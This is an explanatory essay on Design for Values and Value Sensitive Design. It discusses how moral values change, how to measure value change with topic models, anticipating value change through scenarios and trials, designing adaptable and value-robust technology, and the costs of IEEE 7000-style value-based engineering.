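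If she and many other people keep reaching the same conclusion in other situations, society may come to understand justice as distribution according to need. This is called value adaptation. In a society that had no idea of justice, repeated quarrels over food might produce one, which would be value emergence.

The main example given of emergence is sustainability. The term dates from 1713, when it referred to replenishing German forests, and similar worries go back to antiquity. But those problems, and the responses to them, were local. The same problem began to recur around the world only in the twentieth century, after pesticides, nuclear accidents and other disasters. Neither people who valued development nor people who valued conservation had a way to deal with it, and sustainability combined the two values.

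The "right to be forgotten" is harder to classify. The internet kept everything, so a teacher could lose her job over an old photograph with alcohol bottles in it. People in Europe gained a right to demand the removal of such traces after the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about it in 2014. This right seems to reverse the internet's original ideal of remembering everything, though a British law of 1974 already let people leave some criminal convictions behind after a period of rehabilitation. Van de Poel and Kudina concede that the case could be dynamism, adaptation or emergence. Which one it is depends on how broadly one describes the old value. If the old value was that people deserve a fresh start, the internet only required a new application of it.

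The pragmatist account has the advantage of treating value change as more than a matter of fashion. Sustainability became a value because of a real problem, and van de Poel and Kudina argue that whether a new value solves a problem depends largely on the external world and not primarily on what people believe.

However, on their account an inquiry starts only when someone feels uneasy, and some harms make nobody uneasy. When mapping software erased isolated wetlands, the planners who used the maps did not know that anything was missing. Unease can also end without the problem being solved, as when people stop complaining about cameras because they have given up.

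Telling these apart requires judging whether the problem has really gone away, and that judgement itself relies on values. Van de Poel and Kudina accept this, and think that people assess the situation and the values together, then justify the result by how well it fits with earlier judgements and with those of others. Critics will find this circular, since a society's values could be coherent and still be bad. A pragmatist can answer that people can only start from the values and judgements they already have, and that situations will eventually arise that bad values cannot handle. Those values may harm people for a long time before that happens.

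### Does the value change, or only the belief?

Moral realists hold that what is valuable does not depend on what anyone thinks or wants, so they would say that people who start to care about pedestrians are discovering something that was true all along. The rival view that van de Poel considers reduces values to desires. It easily explains value change, because desires change, but it does not easily explain why a racist society's desires don't make racism good. Most of its defenders therefore appeal to refined desires, such as the desires people would have if they were fully informed.

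Van de Poel suggests treating value change as a change in justified beliefs about what is valuable, which lets us discuss it without settling this dispute. New information or experience can give people good reasons to revise these beliefs, whether or not the underlying value has changed.

He applies this to the contraceptive pill, which is often said to have transformed sexual morality. In the Netherlands, many people had privately become more liberal before the pill arrived around 1963, though the public standard was still conservative. Family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives that often failed, because they did not want to add to the number of abortions, but the pill was reliable. Women could also take it for medical reasons, which made it less taboo. By 1976, 40 per cent of Dutch women used it.

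This explains why people's views changed, but such a change can be moral progress, regress or neither, and sometimes we don't know which. Van de Poel does not judge the sexual revolution, but he doubts that what was morally acceptable changed along with people's views, because he sees no obvious factor that would have changed it.

The contraceptive pill may be a case of a technology changing morality. It greatly reduced the risk that sex would lead to an unwanted pregnancy, and that risk was one of the better arguments for the old rules about sex. A realist can reply that the underlying value, not exposing people carelessly to serious harm, stayed the same while the facts changed. Both sides can agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether to call it a change in morality.

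The dispute matters to designers because it determines how we should judge their predecessors. Decades ago, a car designer might have thought only about the people inside the car. If realism is true, he was mistaken, because pedestrians' lives mattered just as much then. If values are the desires of the time, he met the standard of his day, which later changed. If they are the desires of fully informed people, he may have been mistaken, since well-informed people at the time might have wanted cars that were less dangerous to pedestrians.

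If we judge designers by whether their beliefs were justified, a designer can be mistaken without being at fault. This was true of the early designers of wind turbines if they had no evidence that the noise was harmful. The car designer has a weaker excuse, because newspapers reported pedestrian deaths.

Van de Poel thinks the practical effect is much the same on either view, since a device built on the best knowledge of its day may later become unacceptable. He is right about the device, but the two views give designers different advice. If earlier designers were overtaken by a change in values, today's designers can do little except prepare for further change.

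If earlier designers were mistaken, today's designers are probably making mistakes too, and some people are probably already pointing them out. One example is the person in van de Poel's audience who asked whether anyone should design a battery cage at all. A team that treats such objections as possible moral knowledge, rather than merely a minority preference, has a chance to correct its design before public opinion forces it to.

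### Measuring value change

Researchers can study texts to try to find out whether and when values have changed. Counting a word such as "privacy" is not enough, because authors often address a value without naming it. An engineer may write about encryption, for example, and never mention privacy. Words can also have other meanings, as when an author uses "private" to refer to private ownership.

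De Wildt and colleagues therefore use probabilistic topic models. The algorithm searches a large collection of documents for words that tend to appear together. A "topic" is a group of these words with a probability for each, and the researcher decides what it stands for. They steer the algorithm by giving it "anchor words" for each value. Their privacy topic picked up an article on combining the readings of smart electricity meters, a recognised way to protect privacy, even though the word "privacy" did not appear in the article's title, keywords or abstract.

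Choosing anchor words takes judgement. In a set of 21,731 articles on nuclear energy, the anchor "sustainability" alone produced a topic that also contained words such as "proliferation". Adding "renewable energy" improved the topic, but it still missed 293 articles that mentioned sustainability or similar words, including some about using resources responsibly. In the end the researchers used a group of near-synonyms, such as "sustainable", "renewable" and "durable".

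They then tested a hypothesis about each of van de Poel's five types. These are some of the results:

- In academic articles on energy policy, sustainability appears in the 1970s, although authors did not use the word until the late 1980s. More than 40 per cent of the articles now address it.
- Efficiency and economic viability almost always come first in discussions of an energy technology, and justice appears only in the last decade or so.
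- In articles on nuclear energy, economic viability was the most prominent value until the late 1980s, and safety gained importance afterwards.
- Of eight conceptions of privacy, the one concerning communication grew, but none replaced the others.

The finding on privacy usefully corrects the idea that one meaning replaces another, but the one on justice is more worrying for Design for Values. TU Delft's *From energy justice framework to claims of injustice* adds that by the time people consider such values, a technology is usually in mass production and few design options remain.

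The date for sustainability is uncertain. De Wildt and colleagues suggest that words such as "renewable" may have expressed the idea before it had its present name. But after the 1973 oil crisis, governments also had reason to want renewable energy because it reduced their dependence on imported oil. A 1975 article on solar power may have been about sustainability or security of supply, and the model could easily count either as sustainability.

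How often articles discuss a value is also a doubtful measure of its importance. As De Wildt and colleagues acknowledge, more articles on nuclear safety may mean that people care more about safety, or that engineers have found more ways to improve it. They also do not conclude that concern about safety caused the decline in new reactors, since some studies suggest that American orders had stopped before safety became the main worry.

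Published texts also reflect what people are willing to say in public, which can differ from what they think. Van de Poel cites surveys from countries such as Sudan and Djibouti, where female genital cutting is widespread although few people say they support it. People may go along with a practice because each wrongly believes the others approve. A researcher who studied only public statements or behaviour there could miss that most people had already changed their minds. Similarly, a researcher who studied Dutch sermons and newspapers in 1960 might have missed the change in private views on sex.

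None of these methods can establish that a value is morally valid. De Wildt and colleagues say their approach suits societal values, meaning those that members of a society or group hold, better than moral values. They add that a change in societal values is at most an indication of a change in moral ones. De Wildt and van de Poel (2023) are less careful in *ValueMonitor software*. Their tool uses the same technique, but they describe it as a way to analyse how "moral values" have changed. If articles arguing for racial segregation became more common, a topic model would show segregation rising in importance, and the graph could look the same as the one for sustainability.

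## Designing technology so that it can be corrected later

Advocates of VSD can reply that late effects and changing values are not a serious objection to the method, because it is iterative. If a problem turns up late, designers can revise their earlier conclusions, as Friedman's team did with informed consent.

De Reuver, van Wynsberghe and colleagues (2020), in *Digital platforms and responsible innovation*, accept part of this reply. They agree that VSD is iterative, and they think many of its practitioners already want to follow a product through its whole life. But a team can revise its work many times before release and never look at it afterwards. The eight essential features of VSD that Friedman and colleagues listed in 2006 do not include attention to a product's whole life. According to de Reuver and colleagues, Friedman and Hendry's 2019 book on the method does not explicitly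 discuss it either.

Van de Poel observed in 2024 that most work on Design for Values had focused on the early phases, such as eliciting values, specifying them and handling conflicts between them, and that researchers had paid less attention to how people use, operate and maintain the finished product. The method allows for later correction, but its practitioners have given much less thought to how to do it.

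Some technologies also have no clear beginning at which a team could have specified values. Pozzi and Tacq give the example of software that predicts which patients will misuse opioids. It developed out of simpler systems for keeping patient records, so anyone who wants to improve it has to change a system that already exists. A patient's risk score may take into account her criminal history or a sexual assault she has suffered, and a doctor may trust the score more than what she says about her own drug use.

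Van der Weij and colleagues suggest three responses to value change. Designers can try to anticipate it, experiment with a technology and monitor it after release, or build in features that make change easier to deal with. In TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology* (2023), van de Poel says that designers could not possibly use all three methods in every project. They therefore need to know what each can do.

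### Anticipating moral change

Planners often use scenarios, or descriptions of possible futures. 4TU, a federation of Dutch universities of technology, finds three common faults in them. The writers rely on technologists and treat moral questions haphazardly, they describe futures in which nobody disagrees, and they assume that a new technology won't change people's moral beliefs.

Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding developed the techno-ethical scenario to avoid these faults, in *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (2010). Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, describes its three steps:

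1. **Sketch the moral landscape.** The writers describe the technology and the current beliefs, practices and regulations that bear on it, sometimes with their history.
2. **Generate potential controversies.** They collect the promises people make for the technology and the objections that critics may raise. They then work out the likely replies and counter-replies, with the help of a catalogue of arguments from past disputes about technology.
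3. **Construct closure.** They judge which resolution of the debate is most plausible, and describe how beliefs, practices and regulations would change as a result.

The original example was about biomedical nanotechnology and the rules for medical experiments on people. It was set in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030, so someone could now compare most of it with what happened.

A hypothetical design team applying the steps to Google Glass before its release would begin by noting that people may take photographs in public but usually do not film strangers at dinner. It would then compare the promise of hands-free information with the complaint that bystanders cannot tell when the camera is on. Defenders would reply that phones have cameras too, and critics would answer that people can see someone holding up a phone. The debate might end with a ban in cinemas and gyms, with a visible recording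 light, or with everyone getting used to the device. The team could see that a recording light would be useful in most of these outcomes without knowing which one would occur.

The same technology can also change values in different ways, depending on how people organise its use. Researchers at TU Delft describe three futures for self-driving cars. If people own and control their cars, responsibility for accidents may become more important, but little else needs to change. If the cars are a form of public transport, individual freedom may matter less and fair access to transport more. If people own the cars but a central system directs the traffic, it becomes possible to address safety, sustainability and accessibility across the whole road network.

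Van der Weij and colleagues mention other ways to anticipate value change. De Wildt and Schweizer applied cross-impact balances to digital voice assistants and gene drives. In this method, researchers judge how each possible development would help or hinder the others, then look for combinations that fit together. Using science fiction for this purpose takes much less time and expertise.

Brey objects that a techno-ethical scenario describes the moral debate people are likely to have, whereas designers need to know which issues deserve debate. A technology can be so complex or opaque that an important issue attracts no attention. A scenario about public controversy over mapping software would probably have left out the vanishing wetlands. The public may also argue about an issue because of a misunderstanding. The third step has the same weakness, since the most plausible resolution may be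 unjust.

Anticipation can also draw attention to the wrong things. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, Van de Poel (2015) recalls the "grey goo" scenario, in which tiny robots replicate out of control and consume all the matter on Earth. Eric Drexler, who came up with the scenario, later said that it was unlikely and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention. In a paper on TU Darmstadt's website, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann questions whether responsible innovation requires knowledge of possible futures.

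Nordmann's doubt is reasonable if a team treats a scenario as a forecast. But the Glass team could have used its scenario as a reason to ask bystanders what they thought. Teams can also identify some issues without a scenario. Brey points out that people knew early on that nuclear power would produce radioactive waste, no matter how engineers developed it. A team can deal with such built-in issues first and watch for the more speculative ones.

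### Introducing a technology as an experiment

Van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology is in effect an experiment on society, because unexpected consequences remain likely however well designers try to anticipate them. He calls a technology experimental if people have little operational experience with it. Google Glass was experimental, for example, while another bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear energy is a mixed case, because engineers have run power stations for more than fifty years but have hardly any experience of storing waste safely for up to 10,000 years.

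A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) calls the spread of the smartphone one of the biggest social experiments in history. If Apple had launched a revolutionary cancer drug instead of the iPhone, the public would have insisted on a decade of trials first.

Van de Poel wants to make such accidental experiments deliberate. A company or government would introduce the technology gradually, monitor its effects and use what it learned to improve both the technology and the way it was introduced. The philosopher Karl Popper had already recommended "piecemeal" social reform, with trials in a limited part of society. The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought planners who know little should take small steps, and Collingridge also favoured trial and error.

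A gradual rollout is a proper trial only if someone measures the effects that matter. Dutch voting machines spread over more than a decade, but officials learned little about whether the counts were right because they had no independent way to check them. The organisers of a trial should also decide in advance which results would end it and who has the power to end it. They should keep the old technology available until they know whether the new one works, as the Netherlands happened to do with paper ballots.

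An experiment on society also needs a moral justification. In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, Martin and Schinzinger proposed informed consent, as in medical research. Van de Poel finds this hard to apply. A patient who consents to a drug trial usually accepts a risk only to herself, but an explosion at a chemical plant affects the whole neighbourhood. It may be impossible to identify everyone at risk, and if each of them had to agree, any one person could veto a project that would greatly benefit the rest.

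Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests and exposure to the risk. Van de Poel points out that if the group has to be unanimous, a single member can still veto the experiment. If a majority is enough, it is doubtful that this is still informed consent, because some people will be subject to an experiment that they and their representatives rejected. The information a rational person would want may also not exist yet, which is why the organisers are running an experiment.

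He therefore starts from four broader principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice. These seem better suited to technology, since a trial can respect people's autonomy through a fair public decision even if not everyone agrees. But they give less protection to an individual who wants no part in the trial. They also leave the organisers to judge how much harm is acceptable for how much benefit, and that judgement depends on values that the trial may change.

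Small trials also miss effects that depend on scale. A trial with a thousand pairs of smart glasses can show how people feel about meeting a wearer, but not how they would feel if almost everyone they met wore a pair, or whether anyone could still comfortably refuse to. The organisers would have to keep monitoring as use spread, while the technology became steadily harder to withdraw.

### Monitoring and redesign

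De Reuver and colleagues propose that designers continue the conceptual, empirical and technical investigations of VSD for as long as a product is in use. They developed the proposal for digital platforms, whose uses nobody can fully foresee. They add a fourth activity, reflexivity, in which designers ask whether the product still serves important values and whether they should aim at other values too.

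They explain reflexivity by distinguishing two levels of learning. In first-order learning, designers find better ways to achieve their existing goals, while in second-order learning they question the goals themselves. Without reflexivity, a team could monitor a product for years and learn only how well it met its original standards.

De Reuver and colleagues illustrate this with Uber, which tried to reduce discrimination by hiding a passenger's name and photograph until the driver had accepted the ride. But in a 2016 experiment by Ge and colleagues, drivers in Boston cancelled more than twice as often on passengers with African American-sounding names, and African American passengers in Seattle waited up to 35 per cent longer. Some drivers also avoided certain areas or groups of people because they worried that prejudiced passengers would give them low ratings, which created further bias.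 However, a study in Los Angeles found much smaller racial differences in waiting times for ride-hailing services than for ordinary taxis.

A company could respond to these findings with first-order learning, for example by giving less weight to ratings from consistently biased raters. De Reuver and colleagues think the assaults on female passengers required second-order learning. They argue that neither freedom from bias nor safety fully captures what was wrong, because the violence would still be unacceptable if men suffered it equally, and its discriminatory character is part of what makes it so bad.

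This may describe the wrong better, but Uber probably did not need a new value to notice the danger. People have long worried about getting into a stranger's car. In 2018 the company announced better screening of drivers, an emergency button and a way to share a ride with trusted contacts, and an ordinary concern for safety would have justified all three. The case is stronger evidence that someone has to keep looking for harm than that designers have to revise their list of values.

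De Reuver and colleagues also propose "moral sandboxing" to discover problems before release. Software developers use a sandbox, a closed test environment, to try out new code without damaging the real system. In a moral sandbox, designers would invite people to use or extend a product freely and watch for behaviour that violates a value. The designers would stop when participants found it hard to produce new violations. They would then give a test version to selected users and monitor the product after launch.

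A sandbox could help a company find ways to cheat a rating system, because testers might enjoy looking for them. It is less likely to reveal assaults, since people who would attack a passenger have good reason to behave well while the company is watching. De Reuver and colleagues acknowledge that their case for sandboxing at Uber is more speculative than the rest of their proposal.

Monitoring also requires attention to people outside the design team. De Reuver and colleagues warn that designers who work on a product from beginning to end may be too involved to notice its unintended consequences, and recommend that ethicists take part throughout. Another option is ValueMonitor, which applies de Wildt's topic models to collections of text. De Wildt told Lafuente Alcazar and Dokkum (2023), in *How to better understand value change*, that it could save designers time and draw their attention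 to values that people raise in public debate but a project's direct stakeholders never mention.

At the time of the interview, the pilot version covered only Dutch news articles from a fairly short period. De Wildt planned to add scientific articles and policy documents, but mixing sources makes trends harder to interpret. He had noticed that scientists write about privacy more positively than journalists do, and he wondered how well Twitter represents what society thinks. Adding a source might make the graph for a value rise or fall even if nobody had changed their mind.

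Topic models need a lot of text, which is a more serious difficulty for early warning. De Wildt and colleagues found that their results were less reliable when a value seldom appeared, particularly in the first years of a technology, when its design is easiest to change. They suggest that a model without preset anchor words might pick up values nobody expected, but only once there is a substantial literature on them. ValueMonitor therefore seems better suited to deciding when to revise an established technology than to catching a problem with a new one.

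Topic models also show only correlations, and designers often need to know causes. Suppose complaints about privacy increase after a company updates its doorbell camera. If the update caused the increase, the company should change the camera. If people are reacting to a scandal at another company, the camera's maker may need to explain itself better or reconsider its whole approach to data.

*Value Change Sensitive Design* (2025) proposes a method for studying how and why a project changes. It treats every part of a project as changeable, whereas VSD researchers have usually treated most of the structure as stable. Designers would use a diagram to record the project's values and other core elements before and after an event, then work out what caused the change using process tracing, a technique from historical research. The method covers a project from the first design through to maintenance,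 so it addresses the gap that van de Poel identified. But a team can trace a cause only after something has changed, and this is easier if the team has kept good records from the start.

### Designing for change

None of this helps if the product cannot be changed. In 2018 van de Poel proposed technical features for dealing with value change, and van der Weij and colleagues later developed them into three design strategies.

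An adaptable product is one whose parts or configuration people can change. OVAM, the Flemish public waste agency, gives buildings as an example. Architects usually design a home or an office for a particular size of family or way of working. When needs change, the owners renovate or demolish the building, often long before the structure has worn out. Versatile rooms and parts that builders can take apart let owners alter the building instead.

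Flexibility in use means that people can use a product in different ways without altering it. Van der Weij and colleagues mention a thermostat that people can set by hand, which lets a household turn the heating down if it comes to care more about energy. The household can also turn the heating up. Flexibility lets users act on their own values, which is useful if those values improve but does little for indirect stakeholders, such as people climate change will affect.

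Adaptability is most useful when designers have no idea what will change, but it adds to the cost whether or not anyone ever needs it. A movable wall costs more than a fixed one, and a family may never move it. Designers therefore have to decide which parts are worth making adaptable, which still requires them to anticipate some of what might change.

A value-robust design remains "good enough" without later changes to the product, even if people come to rank, understand or specify the relevant values differently. Van der Weij and colleagues distinguish value robustness from technical robustness, the capacity to keep working when conditions change. A building that uses little energy even as the climate gets hotter is technically robust. Whether it is also value-robust depends on how people would judge it if, say, they began to care more about its materials.

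Engineers sometimes combine these strategies. *Designing value-robust circular systems through changeability* (Bertoni, Machchhar and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework and case studies for making systems value-robust by making them changeable. However, engineers often use "value" to mean the benefit stakeholders get from a system, so a system can be value-robust in this sense and still be unjust.

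### Choosing a robust design

To design for value robustness, Van der Weij and colleagues suggest that designers write down several sets of values, including today's, and choose the option that scores best on average across them. An invented example shows how much this rule can affect which option they choose.

Suppose a team is choosing among three designs for a home energy system. People today care most about performance, but the team thinks they might later care most about privacy or sustainability. The team scores each design out of 10 under each of these three priorities. Design A maximises performance, B compromises among all three values, and C gives up a little performance to protect privacy.

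| Design | Today's ranking | Privacy first | Sustainability first | Average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5.0 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7.0 | 3 |

A is the best design for today's values, C has the highest average score, and B has the highest minimum score. If "good enough" means scoring at least 5 under every ranking, only B passes. So the rule van der Weij and colleagues propose can select a design that fails their own definition of value robustness.

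The average treats the three rankings as equally likely. If the team has other probabilities, it can weight the scores by them. C has a higher expected score than B unless the probability of the sustainability ranking is above 40 per cent. A beats C only if today's ranking is more than seven times as likely as the privacy ranking. If the team cannot estimate the probabilities, equal weights are not neutral, because the result depends on how the team divides up the possible futures. Suppose it splits the sustainability future into two versions, one about carbon and one about raw materials, and the designs score the same in both. The average for C drops to 6 and that for B to 6.5, so B wins, although neither the designs nor the world has changed.

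Choosing a rule is itself a value judgement. A team that uses the average accepts that a very good result in one future can make up for a bad one in another, even if the two results would affect different people. A team that looks only at the worst score gives up 2 points today to guard against a future that may be very unlikely. The more serious and irreversible a failure would be, the stronger the case for B. For a cheap device that its owner will replace in three years, C or even A may be sensible.

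The team also has to decide which future rankings to include. It should leave out any that no one could have a good reason to adopt, such as one that disregards the privacy of an unpopular minority.

Suppose the team could build an adaptable version of A that someone could later convert into B or C, lowering its score by 1 point. It would score 10 today, 8 if privacy came first and 5 if sustainability did, for an average of 7.7, which is better than C. This version has the best average as long as converting it lowers the score by less than 2 points. These figures assume that somebody notices the change in values and converts the technology straight away.

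### Who makes the correction

Designers cannot always make a product both robust and adaptable. Van der Weij and colleagues note that designers may achieve technical robustness by limiting how people can change or use the product. A sealed phone, for example, survives a fall into water, but its owner cannot easily replace the battery. Protection against misuse can also make a product harder to change, as with the voting machine chips that nobody could reprogram.

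People can also change an adaptable product for the worse. eBay lets almost anyone offer goods for sale, and users have advertised children, spouses and girlfriends. Companies can use updates to remove privacy settings as well as add them. De Reuver and colleagues describe ways to limit such changes, including setting conditions for outside developers and restricting what their software can access. But strict controls can drive developers away, and companies are under pressure to launch quickly.

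After launch, the options narrow further. Other companies' products come to depend on a platform's core, so de Reuver and colleagues recommend that the owner keep the core stable and make small changes at the edges, such as new entry rules or a different rating system. This advice is realistic, but it may leave a moral problem in the core. If a platform's whole business depends on collecting personal data, changing the entry rules will do little to protect its users' privacy.

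Someone must also have the duty and the authority to make corrections. De Reuver and colleagues assign the duty to the platform provider, who should not leave it to outside scholars to suggest remedies. Pozzi and Tacq agree in principle but point out that this helps little in practice when the provider does nothing. They want methods for people who have no formal power over a technology, such as patient activists in the case of the opioid scores.

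Their model is Turkopticon, a tool for people who do small paid tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which did not guarantee them a minimum wage. Turkopticon added workers' reviews to the site's interface so that other workers could decide whether a task was worth taking, and it helped workers contact one another. Outsiders had corrected part of a design that its owner had left alone. They could do this because that part lacked information, which workers could supply themselves, but they could not make anyone pay a minimum wage.

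Even inside an organisation, the people who notice a problem may be unable to correct it. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, examines drone swarms that help emergency services search disaster areas. Designers decide early on which alerts an operator sees first. Over time, these decisions become part of training, procedures and job descriptions, until they define how the work ought to be done. Operators may remain formally responsible while losing any practical chance to interrupt the system or interpret a situation differently. The software might take an afternoon to change, but the emergency service would also have to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures, and an operator may have no power to order either.

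## What it costs to specify values for each application

Monitoring, trials and adaptable parts add to the work of Design for Values, and a team has to repeat much of that work for each new product. If the work costs too much, companies will skip it or do it badly, however good the method is. Yet researchers have published very little about how many days it takes or how much money it saves.

### Why the work recurs

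A team can borrow someone else's conception of a value, but norms and requirements depend on the product and the people around it. Van de Poel notes that a ship made of plastics and composites needs quite a different specification of safety from a steel one. Its builders may agree with steel shipbuilders about what safety means and still be unable to use their requirements.

The same product may also need a new specification in another country. Jongsma and Jongepier (2020), in *Value-sensitive design and global digital health*, point out that people in Bangladesh often share a mobile phone with their partner and children, both to save money and because it is customary. A health app designed for one user per phone could show a woman's test results to her whole family.

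They also describe a VSD project on vaccine supplies in rural Africa. The researchers designed a mock-up of a system for clinics to report that they had run out of vaccines. It offered a choice of languages, because users of the existing system did not speak the language it was in, and it let them answer some questions with "I don't know". Local organisations then warned that this answer sounded very negative in the local language. Respect was one of the project's two central values, but the researchers needed someone who knew the language to tell them this, because analysing the concept of respect would not have revealed it.

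Most of the tasks in a Design for Values process recur for similar reasons:

| Task | What differs between applications |
|---|---|
| Finding stakeholders | Who uses the product and whom else it affects |
| Interviews and surveys | What these people care about and how they live |
| Analysis | Which norms and laws apply, and what they require |
| Deliberation over conflicts | Which values conflict in this design |
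| Prototypes and tests | The product itself |
| Monitoring | What people end up doing with it |

Each project also needs people who understand both the ethics and the engineering.

### An illustrative cost model

Suppose an organisation builds *n* applications that must protect privacy. Working out a conception of privacy takes *F* days of staff time, and specifying it for one application takes *s* days. If each team works out its own conception, the total is *n*(*F* + *s*) days. If the teams share one, the total is *F* + *ns* days. The table uses invented figures, with *F* = 40 and *s* = 25.

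| Applications | Starting afresh (days) | Sharing the conception (days) | Days per application when sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 5 | 325 | 165 | 33 |
| 20 | 1,300 | 540 | 27 |
| 100 | 6,500 | 2,540 | 25.4 |

With 20 applications, sharing a conception saves 760 days. But specification takes up 500 of the remaining 540 days, and each further application adds 25. Sharing therefore cannot reduce the total by more than a factor of 2.6 for any number of applications, the ratio of 65 days per application to 25. Once the teams share a conception, halving its development time would save 20 days, the same as cutting one day from each specification.

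The benefit of sharing is probably smaller than in the model, where one conception suits every application. Friedman's team had to revise its conception of informed consent after seeing how people reacted to constant requests, and a conception of privacy based on one person per phone does not suit a family that shares a phone. If designers had to repeat a quarter of the conceptual work for each later application, the total for 20 applications would rise from 540 days to 730.

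The model also leaves out work done after release. Monitoring each application for five days a year would add 1,000 days over ten years, almost twice the time spent on design. On the other hand, teams get faster with practice. A team that has specified privacy for nineteen health apps should need less time for a twentieth, though perhaps not for a different kind of product, such as a car.

### How thoroughly researchers do the work

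In *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann (2018) reviewed the academic literature on VSD from 1996 to 2016. They searched four online libraries and the method's own website, found 229 contributions and were able to read 219. Of these, 106 applied none of VSD's three investigations, 63 only analysed values, 22 contributed to individual techniques and 11 proposed extensions to the method. The remaining 17 were projects that developed a technology using all three investigations.

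| What the 17 projects reported | Number of projects |
|---|---|
| Going back and forth between the investigations | 4 |
| A specific or reproducible way of finding stakeholders | 3 |
| Possible harms and benefits | 9 |
| Empirical methods that others could reproduce | 11 |
| Possible conflicts between values | 7 |
| A structured method for dealing with these conflicts | 1 |

Three projects explained how they found their stakeholders. One held a brainstorming session, one combined a literature review with interviews, and one classified people by how they would interact with the technology. Many of the others worked with broadly defined groups. Cenci and Cawthorne (2020) conclude from this in *Refining Value Sensitive Design* that if a team identifies its stakeholders poorly, designers or funders end up choosing the values, or the team takes them from a ready-made ethical framework.

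The review's count of 17 may be too low. It covers only what researchers reported, and some may have iterated without mentioning it. Companies that use VSD may never publish anything. But the count also includes the vaccine project, whose empirical investigation was still under way when the researchers published, so it may instead be too high.

The review does not show that cost is to blame either. Winkler and Spiekermann mention lack of time as one reason a team might not repeat its investigations, but they collected no data on time or money, and their main complaint is that newcomers get too little guidance. *Values in Design Methodologies for AI* likewise found only limited use of VSD in practitioners' design methodologies, with some progress in recent years. Teams might avoid the method because it is expensive, because it is poorly explained, or because their managers do not care.

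### IEEE 7000 and value-based engineering

In 2021 IEEE published a standard, IEEE 7000, that offers the guidance VSD lacks. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain the approach that goes with it. Both worked on the standard, Spiekermann as vice-chair of the working group. Roughly, the process has five steps:

1. The team describes the product's context and asks stakeholders what harms and benefits it might have, how it might affect people's character, and which of their personal principles it touches. These questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics.
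2. The team sorts the answers into clusters. Each has a core value, such as privacy, and several "value qualities", such as informed consent. The team then uses law and philosophy to fill the gaps.
3. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the clusters.
4. The team turns each quality into a requirement, for instance that laypeople can understand a request for consent.
5. For each requirement, the team asks what could prevent the product from meeting it, and designs a control against each threat.

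The team records the whole chain in a register, so anyone can later trace a technical feature back to the value behind it. This is more precise than VSD, but the work multiplies. If a product had 14 clusters with five qualities each, and each requirement faced two threats, the team would have to design and document 140 controls.

A single application can realistically involve 14 clusters of values. Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar (2019), in *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering*, tested a draft of the standard with a start-up planning online video consultations with doctors. The company had listed 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. The exercise produced 93, which the researchers grouped into 14 clusters. If specification took 25 days, as in the cost model, the company would have less than two days for each cluster.

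The 93 values came from 18 pairs of students on an innovation management course, who imagined what patients, doctors and others would say. Two value experts supervised them. Spiekermann and colleagues acknowledge that the students were not real stakeholders. They say a company ought to consult managers, a technical expert, patients of various ages, healthy and chronically ill people, doctors who like video calls and those who don't, insurers and several others, about fifteen kinds of people in all. Interviewing four of each, at half a day per interview including the analysis, would take 30 days. So the invented figure of 25 days for the whole specification may be much too low for a product like this one.

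Following the process's recommendations also costs money. According to Spiekermann and Winkler, value-based engineering often calls for a different system architecture, so an organisation that applies it to an existing product must be prepared to "heavily invest". It may have to drop suppliers who refuse access to their systems, and sometimes build a component itself. The chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform told Spiekermann that the approach would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system", and that he would definitely use it again. His figure is an impression of how much the way of working changes, so other organisations cannot use it to set a budget.

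IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* describes a more ordinary commercial project. The Austrian consultancy msg Plaut held a series of workshops for a large private education provider that was getting new business software with an AI assistant. The consultancy's head of requirements engineering reports that the workshops revealed risks early and helped win the trust of the client's works council. She doesn't say how many workshops there were, how many staff hours they took or what they cost, and a consultancy has an interest in presenting its work as a success.

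Nobody appears to have published a figure for *s* from a real project, but systems engineers have a calibrated model for estimating their own work. *Economic Value of Systems Engineering*, part of the profession's reference work SEBoK, explains that the model estimates the person-months a project needs from its size and 14 other factors, such as staff experience. A similar model for values would need records from many projects. At present, a manager who asks what Design for Values will cost can get only a guess.

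### People, budgets and authority

IEEE 7000 requires organisations to commit to allocating enough time and resources to ethical requirements. Winkler (2023), in *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, notes that it is unclear whether this commitment covers the whole process or only defining the requirements. As far as he knows, VSD specifies no organisational conditions.

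The standard also describes seven special roles, among them a risk lead, a user advocate and a transparency manager. The most demanding is the value lead, who guides the work of finding values and translating them into the design. This person should know ethics, engineering and management, and have the tact to bring the three together. Winkler, who is sympathetic to the standard, wonders where a company would find such an employee. He concludes that only sophisticated development teams should try to use the standard.

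*Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design*, from WU, the Vienna university where Spiekermann teaches, reports that more than 250 students have learned the method since 2021 and that 43 professionals passed a certification programme in its first nine months. Very few people have been trained so far compared with the number of software projects in the world.

Another option is to make ethicists members of the design team. Moerenhout, Hunter and Ballantyne (2026), in *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, favour this kind of close collaboration, partly because VSD leaves open who is responsible for the quality of the ethical analysis. They mention a neurotechnology research centre that had its own ethics team for ten years. But in discussing a related method, they warn that an ethicist on a company's payroll has a conflict of interest and may be unable to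 stop a questionable decision. The company would then be paying for an ethical reputation without making its product more ethical.

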